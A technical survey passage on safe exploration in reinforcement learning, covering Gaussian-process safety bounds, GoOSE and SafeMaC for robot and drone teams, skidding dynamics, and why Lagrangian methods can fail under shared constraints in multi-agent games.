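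## Statistical guarantees when the hazards are unknown, for one explorer and for a team

An agent can learn where it is safe without entering an unsafe place if it starts somewhere safe and the hazard changes gradually from place to place. It measures the hazard where it is, calculates how dangerous the surroundings could be at worst, and moves only to places that would be safe even then. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control*, prove such a guarantee for a team that shares its measurements. The proof covers hazards that depend on location, such as storms and walls, but not collisions between the agents.

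### Bounds on an unknown constraint

Suppose each place v has a safety value q(v) and is safe if q(v) ≥ 0. For a warehouse robot, q could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest distance the designers allow. The robot does not know q in advance, but its sensors give a noisy measurement of q wherever it goes.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that turns these measurements into an estimate for every place, with error bars. It treats the safety values at different places as jointly normally distributed. A kernel function k(v, v′) gives the covariance between two places, which is high for neighbours and falls towards zero with distance. After the measurements y, the estimate for a place v and its variance are

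μ(v) = k(v)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(v) = k(v, v) − k(v)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(v)

Here K contains the covariances between the measured places, k(v) contains those between v and the measured places, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The lower and upper bounds on q(v) are then

l(v) = μ(v) − β s(v) and u(v) = μ(v) + β s(v).

The number β is the confidence width. The algorithm keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound it has found so far, so new data can only tighten them.

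For example, suppose the kernel is exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance in metres, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot measures 1.11 at its starting point. The estimate there is 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a confidence width of 3 gives bounds of 0.80 and 1.40. One metre away, the estimate is 0.97, but the standard deviation is 0.48 and the bounds are −0.47 and 2.41. That place is probably safe, but the robot cannot yet rule out that it is dangerous.

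These bounds are reliable only if q is about as smooth as the kernel implies. The formal assumption is that q has norm at most B in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. Given B, one can choose β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds contain the true value of q at every place and time step simultaneously.

### A step outward and a way back

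Suppose the robot also knows that q changes by at most 1 per metre, a Lipschitz condition with constant L = 1. Since q is at least 0.8 at the starting point, it cannot fall below zero within 0.8 metres of that point, so the robot can certify every cell in that circle. On a grid with 10-centimetre spacing, one measurement lets the robot certify 197 cells, including its own.

In general, the robot can certify a cell v if some cell z that it already knows to be safe satisfies

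l(z) − L d(v, z) ≥ 0.

The true value satisfies q(v) ≥ q(z) − L d(v, z) ≥ l(z) − L d(v, z) ≥ 0. Therefore, as long as all the bounds hold, each round of certification adds only safe cells. The certified cells form the pessimistic safe set, which the robot never leaves.

The optimistic safe set uses the upper bound instead and subtracts a small margin ε. With an upper bound of 1.4 and a margin of 0.1, it extends 1.3 metres from the starting point. Cells between 0.8 and 1.3 metres away are undecided, and further measurements at the starting point might certify them. The margin leaves out cells that are only barely safe, because the robot could spend a very long time measuring near them without establishing whether they are safe.

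*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut that skips the Lipschitz constant and certifies a cell if the Gaussian process's own lower bound there is above zero. In the example, this certifies cells up to about 0.68 metres away. The shortcut is convenient, but it makes safety depend entirely on the choice of kernel.

The algorithm keeps a certified cell only if the robot can reach it and return from it through other certified cells. The bottom of a loading ramp, for example, may be far from any obstacle, but a robot that cannot climb the ramp would be stuck there, possibly with no certified cell to move to next. Like the viability kernel, this requirement ensures that the robot always has another safe move.

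### From SafeOpt to GoOSE

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced this way of certifying points in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm for optimising an unknown function under unknown safety limits. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that SafeOpt can try any certified input, whatever it tried before. This suits a machine whose settings an engineer can change at will, but a warehouse robot has to travel through the space between one position and the next.

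SafeMDP (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) added the requirement that the agent have a safe route to each state it visits and a safe route back. It aims only to map as much of the safe region as it can. A later method by Wachi and Sui, SNO-MDP, maps the safe region first and then looks for reward inside it. Prajapat and colleagues object that such methods may waste measurements on areas irrelevant to the task.

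Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause addressed this in 2019 with GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration. GoOSE works together with an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety. The ordinary algorithm proposes a place to visit from the optimistic set. If the place is already certified, the agent goes there. If it isn't, GoOSE looks for the most useful safe measurement in three steps:

1. It ranks the undecided cells, for example by how close they are to the proposed place.
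2. It finds the certified cells where the constraint is still uncertain and where a good result could certify one of the highest-ranked undecided cells.
3. It sends the agent to the most uncertain of these and updates the bounds.

This continues until GoOSE either certifies the proposed place or rules it out. If GoOSE rules it out, the ordinary algorithm proposes another. In a warehouse, a robot with a delivery at the north end would measure clearances on the way there and leave the south end unmapped.

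### SafeMaC: placing a team in an unknown area

Prajapat and colleagues' SafeMaC algorithm extends GoOSE to several agents. Their main example is a group of drones that monitor gorilla nests while avoiding dangerous weather. Each drone can observe a disc around its position. The density of nests ρ and the safety value q are unknown at the start, but the drones can take noisy measurements of both.

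The aim is to find positions for N drones that maximise the coverage

F = Σᵢ Σ ρ(v) / |V|,

where the inner sum runs over the places in drone i's disc that no earlier drone's disc contains, and |V| is the total number of places. Overlapping discs therefore count only once. This makes the function submodular, which means that a drone adds no more coverage to a large team than it would to a part of that team.

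Finding the best positions is NP-hard even if the density is known, so SafeMaC assigns them greedily. It places the first drone where it covers the most, the second where it adds the most coverage, and so on. Suppose four neighbouring cells contain 2, 3, 3 and 2 nests, and each of two drones can watch two adjacent cells. The greedy method places the first drone over the middle two cells, which have 6 nests, and the second can then add only 2, for a total of 8. Placing one drone over each half would have covered all 10. Coverage is a submodular function, and a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy result for such functions is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible.

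Since the true density is unknown, the greedy step uses an upper bound on it, which draws the drones towards places that might contain many nests. Each drone then measures at the most uncertain point in the part of its disc that the earlier drones do not cover, rather than at its centre, because the coverage depends on the density of the whole disc. Prajapat and colleagues call this part of the method, without a safety constraint, MaCOpt. They prove that its average shortfall per round relative to 63% of the optimum shrinks towards zero. In a simulated nest survey in good weather, it achieved up to 25% more coverage than a version that measured only at the centres, which settled on poor positions.

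When the hazards are unknown, SafeMaC alternates between two phases. In the first, optimistic coverage, it assigns discs within the area not yet ruled out as unsafe and targets the point in each disc where the density is most uncertain. In the second, the drones use GoOSE's procedure to certify or rule out any target not yet known to be safe. If this changes the shape of that area, SafeMaC reassigns the discs. Once all the targets are certified, the drones fly to them and measure the density.

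The second phase, optimistic exploration, begins when the density inside the discs is known well enough. The drones now measure the constraint to settle any places in the discs that are still undecided. If some turn out to be unsafe or cut off, the best positions may change, and SafeMaC returns to the first phase. It stops when the discs contain no undecided places and the uncertainty about their density is below a chosen limit. SafeMaC saves measurements because it can leave places outside all promising discs undecided, but in the worst case it still has to explore the whole area.

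Hazards can also split the area into parts that the drones cannot safely travel between. SafeMaC then groups the drones by part and solves a separate placement problem for each group. It can also recommend positions before it finishes, by choosing the best placement inside the certified area assuming the lowest plausible density.

### The theorem and the tests

The main theorem of Prajapat and colleagues has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, no agent ever visits a place with q(v) < 0. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMaC finds positions within a finite number of rounds whose coverage satisfies

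coverage ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best safe coverage − ε_ρ,

where ε_ρ is the chosen limit on uncertainty about the density. If the best placement had a coverage of 0.8 and ε_ρ were 0.05, the theorem would guarantee about 0.46. The comparison is with the best placement in the area that the agents can reach with a small safety margin to spare. A safe area behind a wall of danger does not count, because no safe explorer could get there.

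The theorem assumes that every agent starts in a safe place and moves exactly as commanded, that q is Lipschitz with a known constant, and that the norms of q and ρ have known bounds. Unlike the results for entropy-regularised methods, the safety guarantee covers the whole run, including the learning.

The experiments used three agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with discs that extended five steps in each direction. In one set of environments, the researchers drew both the density and the constraint at random from a Gaussian process. In another, the agents had to avoid rectangular obstacles, with a simulated range sensor that measured the distance to the nearest one. The third used real nest counts from the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary in Cameroon, with cloud cover standing in for dangerous weather. (An appendix gives the size of that grid as 34 by 34.)

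Prajapat and colleagues compared SafeMaC with two alternatives, averaging over 50 runs for each kind of environment. The two-stage method explored the entire reachable area and then optimised coverage. The passive method optimised coverage inside the certified area and learned about the constraint only from the places it visited along the way. It finished quickly but reached much lower coverage. SafeMaC and the two-stage method reached similar coverage, but SafeMaC was up to 50% more sample-efficient. The same pattern held with up to 15 agents and grids of up to 60 by 60 cells.

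These results support the claim about efficiency but provide less evidence about safety on real drones, because the simulated agents moved exactly as commanded and the weather stayed still.

### What changes with a team

Sharing measurements helps every agent. In the starting-point example, one measurement of 1.11 certified a radius of 0.80 metres. If three robots measured the same spot and their average was also 1.11, the lower bound would rise to 0.93 and the number of certified cells would grow from 197 to 277. Robots that measure different spots also help each other, because each measurement narrows the bounds around it.

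The theorem does not prove that a larger team finishes sooner, because its worst-case number of rounds includes a term for the most information the whole team could gather, which grows with the number of agents. Its bound on the time needed to learn the constraint also grows with the size of the reachable area and roughly quadruples if the safety margin is halved. The way Gaussian processes work still makes a speed-up from sharing plausible.

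The safety proof treats the team much like N separate explorers with a common map. They all rely on the same bounds, so they are all safe whenever the bounds hold. The failure probability δ therefore applies to the whole team instead of adding up across agents, as it would if each robot took random actions. But if the map wrongly certifies a cell as safe, it does so for every agent, and several drones could fly into the same storm.

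The theorem does not rule out collisions between agents, because the safety value q(v) depends only on the place and not on whether another drone is there. If two drones fly through the same certified cell at the same moment, the theorem's condition still holds for both. The greedy assignment tends to keep the drones' final positions apart, since overlapping discs add little coverage, but their paths can still cross. SafeMaC chooses destinations and leaves the motion between them to a separate planner.

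In practice, a team needs a coupled constraint on its joint actions or a collision filter on each robot's controls, in addition to the shared map. One could instead define q on the team's joint positions, but three agents on 900 cells have 729 million joint positions, and measuring one would reveal little about most of the others.

The movement of other robots is a further problem because SafeMaC assumes that q stays the same over time, so its bounds only tighten. A measurement that found an aisle clear a minute ago can't guarantee that it is still clear, because another robot may have entered it since.

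### The confidence width in theory and in practice

In the experiments, Prajapat and colleagues fixed the confidence width at 3. The theorem instead uses

B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where B is the bound on the norm of the unknown function, σ is the noise level, and γ measures how much the team could have learned from its measurements so far. Prajapat and colleagues write that a width of 3 gives both safety and efficient exploration in practice. The proof, however, applies only if 3 is at least as large as the value in the formula.

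It is far too small for the randomly drawn constraints. The squared norm of a function drawn from a Gaussian process on a grid of n cells averages n. With 900 cells, the norm is around 30, and the formula requires a width of more than 30. With that width and the noise level in those tests, a single measurement would leave an uncertainty of about 0.95 in either direction, almost as large as the typical variation across the whole map, so the agents would need many measurements to certify anything.

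A less demanding calculation is possible here because the researchers knew the process that generated the constraints. A normally distributed value falls more than 3 standard deviations below its mean with a probability of about 0.13%, so about one of the 900 cells should have a true value below its lower bound. Most such errors are harmless because they matter only where the map marks a cell as safe and its true value is negative. A width of 3 may therefore work well most of the time, but it does not carry the theorem's guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ.

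The norm bound B is the harder problem for users, because they can't determine it in advance for unknown terrain. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler et al., 2024) critiques the safety of this family of methods, and Murali and colleagues cite it for the close link between norm bounds and Lipschitz conditions. If a function's norm is at most B, its values at two points cannot differ by more than B times the distance between them, as defined by the kernel. Murali and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant is often easier to estimate from data than a norm, and their own method needs only the Lipschitz constant.

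### Cheaper bounds

The time needed to compute a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. If three agents each measure once per round and share their data, they have three times as much data as one agent would, and the computation takes about 27 times as long.

Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements taken near each cell. For each cell, the algorithm stores a weighted sum of the nearby measurements and the sum of their weights. A new measurement changes these sums only for cells within a fixed distance λ of it, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has collected.

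The error bound has two parts. The first is Lλ, the most that the true value can change within the averaging distance. The second comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. With the settings used in the simulations on a 20 by 20 grid, the bound is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. More measurements cannot bring it below Lλ, which is 0.08 here, and a wider averaging distance would raise that limit.

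They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They also prove that its final policy is close to the best safe one, but this second guarantee can be loose. The allowed shortfall is 2b/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor and b is an error target that must be larger than Lλ. With b = 0.1 and their discount factor of 0.99, the shortfall could be as large as 20, out of a maximum possible total of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

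In one test, a simulated rover explored a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while a version of SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. That can happen when the confidence parameter is fixed, here at 4.1, instead of derived from the theorem. The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP 674, but the first number cannot be a count of distinct cells, because the grid has only 1,600. The new method needs more steps than SNO-MDP to expand the safe set, so it suits robots with little computing power better than robots that can take only a few measurements.

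### Slippery ground

All the methods so far assume that the agent arrives where it intends to go. If a robot can skid, a certified destination is not enough, since it may end up in the cell next to it. Shinde and colleagues extend GoOSE to this case, assuming that the agent knows the probability of each outcome of its actions. They require three things of a new cell:

- The cell itself must be safe.
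- The agent must have a way to approach it such that every place where it might end up is also safe and allows a return.
- From the cell, the agent must be able to get back to the known safe set with probability one, without ever leaving the certified area.

To check the last condition, the algorithm looks in each cell for an action that could bring the agent closer to the safe set and cannot take it outside the certified area. It discards cells that have no such action. Discarding a cell may cut off the way back from others, so the algorithm repeats the check until it finds no more cells to discard. The agent may skid several times on its way back, but each skid leaves it in a cell from which it can try again.

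Shinde and colleagues tested this on eight simulated maps with craters and similar hazards. On a grid, each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.35 and otherwise ended in one of two diagonal cells. They compared their method with a version of GoOSE that could replan after each move but did not account for skidding. A second set of tests used continuous positions with normally distributed errors.

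| Setting and method | Reached the goal safely | Violated the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, based on GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, new method | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, based on GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous, new method | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous, new method with shrinking width | 88.5% | 9.9% |

The grid results, from 80 trials, show how much the earlier guarantee depends on exact movement. The continuous version had violations because it approximates the safety of all possible arrival points with a single normal distribution and no longer guarantees a way back. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process. The variant in the last row of the table, which reduces the confidence width by 1% whenever the robot finds no way forward, reached the goal more often but also had more violations.

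They also had a simulated robot arm push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping them over. Over 55 trials, the version based on GoOSE violated the limit in 51%, while the new method violated it in 0% or 3.6%, depending on the assumed level of randomness. The algorithm learns a separate safety map around each bottle and allows only positions that are safe on every map. When a bottle moves, its map moves with it, so the safe area can shrink and the robot can lose its guaranteed way back. Robots in a team would pose the same problem for one another, with the added difficulty that they move by themselves.

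### How far the safe region can grow

Yang and colleagues ask how large an agent's feasible zone can become when the agent knows which states are unsafe but not exactly how its actions move it. Their algorithm keeps a list of the next states that are still possible for each state and action. Once the agent has tried everything inside the current zone, the algorithm deletes the next states that the observations contradict and those that would require the dynamics to change faster than the Lipschitz constant allows. It then computes the largest zone that the shorter list permits, and repeats both steps until neither the list nor the zone changes.

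Yang and colleagues call this end point the equilibrium of safe exploration. The final zone may be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge would have, because the agent may be unable to remove some uncertainty about what lies outside the zone while staying inside it. Finding every outcome that can be deleted is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm uses a simpler test that misses some.

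How much of the safe zone the algorithm finds can depend sharply on the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. In a simulation of a vehicle with a position, a speed and five possible accelerations, the true constant was 1.73. With that value, the algorithm found the entire safe zone after eight rounds, and with an estimate of 1.90 it needed ten. With an estimate of 2.00, it stopped after two rounds, having found about 1% of the zone. The outcome also depended on prior knowledge. When the agent knew the exact dynamics only within a radius of 1 around its resting state, it found 0.4% of the zone, but with a radius of 2 it found the whole zone. In a simulation of a pendulum with the standard settings, the final zone covered only about half of the true safe zone.

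An estimate that is too low is worse, because the algorithm could then delete the true outcome and certify unsafe actions. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and gradually lowering it, without going below the true value. This is difficult when the true value is unknown, although they suggest that data from the real system can help to estimate it.

They also note that exploration usually stays within one connected part of the safe zone, and that reaching another part requires a new start there. A team has an advantage because its members can start in different parts, as the drones in SafeMaC can, and measurements from one part may help certify places in another as safe.

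### Zero violations of an average

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent knows neither the costs nor the probabilities of moving between states. They prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm executes satisfies the constraints. The agent can also pursue several goals at once, such as speed and low energy use. After T episodes, its shortfall from the best safe compromise between these goals is proportional to 1/√T, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many episodes.

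As with SOOPER, the constraint limits only an expected cost. This is true even of what the paper calls stepwise safety, where the limit applies to a single step.

The algorithm stays within the limit by mixing policies. It must know one policy that is strictly safer than required, along with that policy's expected cost. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the known policy costs 0.02, and the data so far show only that a promising new policy costs at most 0.5. The algorithm then chooses between the two at random at the start of each episode, and runs the known policy with probability

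(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 0.83.

The average cost is then at most 0.83 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1, which is the limit. In one episode out of six, however, the agent follows a policy whose expected cost may be five times the limit. As the agent learns more about the costs, it can estimate the new policy's cost more precisely and use that policy more often if it is safe.

Li and colleagues also consider agents that know less. An agent that knows a safe policy but not its cost can run the policy repeatedly to estimate the cost and still avoid violations. An agent that knows no safe policy must accept some violations while it searches for one, but their total stays below a constant however long the learning continues.

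None of these versions can enforce a hard constraint, because they all require a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. When the limit is zero, no such policy exists, since costs are never negative.

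## Proofs about agents that share a constraint

When several agents share a constraint, the Lagrangian method can produce a joint policy that violates it. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) prove this with a game of two agents and two actions in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. They also give an algorithm in which agents take turns learning, which can keep every policy tried during training within a limit on expected cost. Under a hard constraint, the Lagrangian method finds a safe policy in principle, but the proofs about learning no longer apply.

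### Other learners and added risks

A safety proof for one agent usually assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same. When robot A shares a space with robot B, the probabilities that A experiences are

P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) π_B(b | s),

where the sum runs over B's actions b. They include B's policy, so they change whenever B learns. Suppose A enters the narrow aisle 1,000 times without a collision because B always waits. If B then starts to enter with probability 0.1, A collides in one meeting out of ten without having changed its own policy, and nothing in A's data warns of this. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, point out that the environment becomes stationary again for A if the other agents keep their policies fixed.

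Risks also add up across agents. In the earlier example of an entropy-regularised policy at temperature 1, a robot took the unsafe action with probability 0.000023 per step, or about once in 44,000 steps. If 20 robots independently follow this policy, some robot takes an unsafe action about once in 2,200 steps. At ten steps per second, the average time between unsafe actions is less than four minutes for the group, compared with more than an hour for a single robot.

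A designer can offset this increase with a fairly small reduction in the unsafe action's soft value. Lowering it by α ln 20, which is 3.0 at temperature α = 1, makes the action 20 times rarer. Collisions between robots increase faster with fleet size because each involves a pair. Twenty robots form 190 pairs and 40 robots form 780, so doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide.

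### A game that defeats the Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method relies on a property called strong duality. Let P* be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is within the budget d. For a penalty weight λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of

reward + λ (d − cost)

over all policies, including those that exceed the budget. D(λ) is never below P*, because the added term is never negative for a policy within the budget. Strong duality means that the lowest value of D(λ), called D*, is equal to P*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this for a single agent, which justifies searching for the right λ instead of handling the constraint directly.

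Alatur and colleagues' counterexample has one state and two agents that share a reward. Each agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and the budget is 1/2. The table gives the reward and cost of each joint action.

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | Reward 3, cost 0 | Reward 2, cost 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | Reward 2, cost 0 | Reward 4, cost 1 |

The joint policy has to be factored, so each agent draws its action independently. If the agents choose action 2 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq and the expected cost is pq. For a given cost, the reward is highest when p + q is smallest, which happens at p = q. The reward is then 3 − 2p + 3p², and the budget allows values of p up to √½, or about 0.71. Over that range the reward is highest at the upper end, where it equals 4.5 − √2, or about 3.09. (The paper also prints 3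 for this optimum, but that is the reward when both agents always choose action 1.)

The penalised reward is linear in p and in q separately, so its maximum occurs where neither agent randomises. If both choose action 1, it equals 3 + λ/2, and if both choose action 2, it equals 4 − λ/2. Mismatched actions always do worse than both choosing action 1. The larger of the two values is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5, so D* is 3.5. This is about 0.41 more than the best factored policy within the budget can earn.

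At λ = 1, the penalised problem has two solutions. If both agents always choose action 1, they stay within the budget but earn only 3. If both always choose action 2, they incur a cost of 1 every time, twice the budget. A Lagrangian method that finds the correct penalty weight can therefore still return the unsafe solution.

The problem can remain even when there is no gap between P* and D*. In a second example, Alatur and colleagues change the reward for mismatched actions from 2 to 3, so the expected reward becomes 3 + pq, and P* and D* are both 3.5. At λ = 1, the penalty cancels the extra reward from choosing action 2, so the penalised reward is 3.5 for every joint policy, and maximising it does not favour safe policies over unsafe ones. The Lagrangian method could also return p = q = 0.5, which is safe, but either agent could still increase the reward by always choosing action 2.

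Strong duality can fail for a single agent as well as for a team. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which it fails because the agent must plan for a range of possible transition probabilities. The duality gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The example matters for safe exploration because the agent usually starts with an uncertain model.

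### What a shared coin would add

Suppose the two agents could see the same coin toss and both chose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. Their expected reward would be (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, which equals the dual value, and their expected cost would be 1/2, which is within the budget.

| Joint policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose action 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One always chooses action 2, the other half the time | 3 | 0.5 |
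| Each chooses action 2 with probability 0.71 | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| Both follow a shared coin | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both always choose action 2 | 4 | 1 |

Agents that flip separate coins cannot achieve the same result, because they sometimes choose mismatched actions and earn only 2, which never happens with a shared coin. Alatur and colleagues use this difference to explain why strong duality fails. A central controller choosing joint actions faces an ordinary constrained problem, for which strong duality holds, but its solution may be impossible to split into independent policies.

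In a cooperative game where all agents observe the full state, the gap D* − P* equals the value the agents lose because they can't coordinate their random choices. For any fixed λ, the controller has a best policy that is deterministic, and separate agents can carry out any deterministic policy. The dual value D* is therefore the same for the controller and for the separate agents, but only the controller is guaranteed to be able to achieve it.

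This also helps reconcile the counterexample with *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023), which proves strong duality for cooperating agents with partial observations. The proof needs a convex set of joint policies. The 2 by 2 game is cooperative too, so both results can be right only if the agents in the theorem may mix whole joint policies, as a shared coin allows. Robots could do this by sharing a random seed. Jordan and colleagues mention 2022 work by Chen and others that uses a Lagrangian method to learn correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate their random choices.

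A shared coin lets the agents make better use of a cost budget, but it does not prevent accidents. If the costly joint action were a collision, the agents would collide in half of all rounds.

### A budget of zero

Under a hard constraint, the budget in the 2 by 2 game is zero. As with the two robots at the aisle, at least one agent must always choose the harmless action, action 1. The best policy is for both to choose it, which gives a reward of 3. The penalised reward is 3 if both choose action 1 and 4 − λ if both choose action 2. Its maximum falls to 3 at λ = 1, so D* = P* = 3 and there is no longer a gap. The unsafe solution ties with the safe one at λ = 1, but only the safe one is optimal at any higher weight. A shared coin would not help, because the agents could still never both choose action 2.

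The argument extends to any cooperative game with finitely many states and actions and a fixed episode length, provided that some policy has zero cost. For each λ, some deterministic joint policy maximises the penalised reward. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough λ makes every unsafe one worse than the best safe one. As with a failure penalty for a single agent, the required λ can be very large when failures are rare. If an unsafe policy earns 1 more in reward than the best safe policy and causes a collision in one episode out of a million, λ must exceed a million.

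For hard constraints, then, staying safe while learning the safe policy is a bigger obstacle than the failure of strong duality. Proofs about learning typically require slack, a gap between the budget and the expected cost of some policy. A budget of zero leaves no slack, as with the policy-mixing method described earlier. In the 2 by 2 game with a budget of 1/2, either agent can create slack of 1/2 by choosing action 1. With a budget of 0.01, the slack is only 0.01, so sample bounds that divide by the square of the slack are 2,500 times larger, and with a budget of zero they are infinite.

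A zero budget also restricts how the agents can change their policies. Agent 1 may always choose action 2 if agent 2 never does, or the other way round. The average of these two safe policies has p = q = 0.5 and incurs the cost in a quarter of all rounds. The agents can switch roles safely only if the first stops choosing action 2 before the second starts. The robots in the warehouse aisle likewise have to pass through "both wait" before they can switch priority.

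### Taking turns

The algorithm of Alatur and colleagues for constrained Markov potential games lets only one agent change its policy at a time. A potential game has a single function of the joint policy, called the potential. When any agent changes its policy alone, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's expected reward. In a cooperative game, the potential is the shared expected reward. Some games in which agents have separate goals also have a potential, including models of traffic in which each driver wants a fast route.

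*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has an approximate potential function, where α measures the error of the approximation. Games therefore satisfy the potential assumption to different degrees, but the theorem of Alatur and colleagues covers only games that satisfy it exactly.

The agents look for a Nash policy, a joint policy within the budget from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone while staying within the budget. They begin with a joint policy that respects the constraint and repeat three steps:

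1. Each agent computes the best policy for itself that keeps the team within the budget, assuming that the others do not change theirs.
2. The agent with the largest improvement adopts its new policy, and the others keep their old ones.
3. If no agent can improve by more than half of a chosen tolerance ε, the algorithm stops.

In the first step, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent constrained Markov decision process, for which strong duality holds. Every change raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most nH in total, so the algorithm must stop within 2nH/ε rounds.

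The 2 by 2 game shows why only one agent may switch. Suppose both start by choosing action 2 half the time, with an expected reward of 2.75 and a cost of 0.25. Either agent could raise the reward to 3 by choosing action 2 every time, which would raise the cost to the limit of 0.5. If both switched at once, the cost would be 1. If only one switches, the other cannot choose action 2 more often without exceeding the limit, and the algorithm stops at a reward of 3. It never finds the policy with a reward of 3.09, because the agents could reach it only by changing together. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not find the best Nash policy.

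The algorithm works only if every intermediate policy stays within the budget. If agents could exceed it slightly, as many single-agent methods allow, the team could get stuck with a joint policy that breaks the constraint and is not a Nash policy.

The agents also need a safe joint policy to start with. With a single constraint, they can look for the joint policy with the lowest cost, which is an ordinary planning problem with a deterministic solution. However, they need the transition probabilities to solve it, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A safe starting policy is also easy to find if each agent's movements depend only on its own actions and the total cost is the sum of the agents' separate costs, as with energy use. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) note in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* that, in general,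 even finding a strategy that satisfies all the shared constraints is NP-hard.

### The cost of learning in turns

So far, the agents knew the transition probabilities, which describe how their actions affect the environment. Alatur and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough when the agents do not know these probabilities. In one case, the agents have a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and joint action. In the other, they can learn only by running policies on the real system, and every policy they run must respect the constraint.

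The main terms of the two bounds are

with a simulator: n S H⁸ A / (ε³ ζ²)

without one: n S² H¹⁰ A / (ε⁵ c²)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions summed over all agents, and ζ and c measure slack. The formulas omit constants and logarithms. The table shows how the bounds change with the problem.

| Change | With a simulator | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance ε | 8 times as many samples | 32 times |
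| Twice as many states | 2 times | 4 times |
| Episodes twice as long | 256 times | 1,024 times |
| Half the slack | 4 times | 4 times |

Taking turns avoids the exponential growth in the number of joint actions. Ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, but they contribute only a factor of 50 to the bound. The number of joint states still grows exponentially, and ten robots on a grid of 16 cells have about 1.1 trillion joint states.

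In the conference version of the paper, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) achieve this by giving each agent a single-agent learning method with zero constraint violations. The agent must know a strictly safe policy at each turn. With high probability, every policy the agents run then stays within the budget, but as with SOOPER, the budget limits only an expected cost.

The guarantee could permit many collisions even in a small problem. With two agents, six steps per episode, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires running each candidate policy for about 47,600 episodes to compare policies reliably. With three policies per round and up to 96 rounds, the comparisons could take about 13.7 million episodes, not counting those in which the agents learn the policies. At a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode, the guarantee would permit about 1.4 million collisions.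 These are worst-case figures, and the agents might need far fewer episodes in practice.

The slack assumption is also much more restrictive for larger teams. The paper defines ζ by the worst case over all policies of the other agents, so each agent must be able to bring the team below the budget whatever the others do. Two robots at the aisle satisfy this, because either can wait. With three robots, no robot can prevent collisions between the other two. The assumption for learning without a simulator adds a condition on the other agents' policies that are compatible with the constraint, but even this fails if two robots together use up the whole budget and leave the third no slack. An ordinary limit on total collisions therefore does not meet the theorem's conditions for teams of three or more.

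### Collisions on a small grid

Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 4 by 4 grid. Two agents start in the bottom left corner and try to reach a target worth 10 points within six steps. Other cells are worth 1 or 2 points. The agents collide and incur a cost of 1 whenever they share a cell other than the start or the target. The budget is 0.1 collisions per episode.

The agents start from a policy that never collides. After they take turns updating for a few rounds, the expected number of collisions per episode, averaged over 20 runs, rises to almost exactly the limit of 0.1. One agent always takes the same route. The other takes a separate route with probability 0.9, and otherwise takes a route on which the two collide once. Solving the dual problem directly can instead produce a policy with one collision in every episode, ten times the limit.

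The result confirms that turn-taking respects the collision limit where the Lagrangian method can fail. Collisions earn extra reward here, so the agents move from a policy with no collisions to one that has as many as the limit allows. The test does not cover safe exploration, because the agents knew the transition probabilities in advance.

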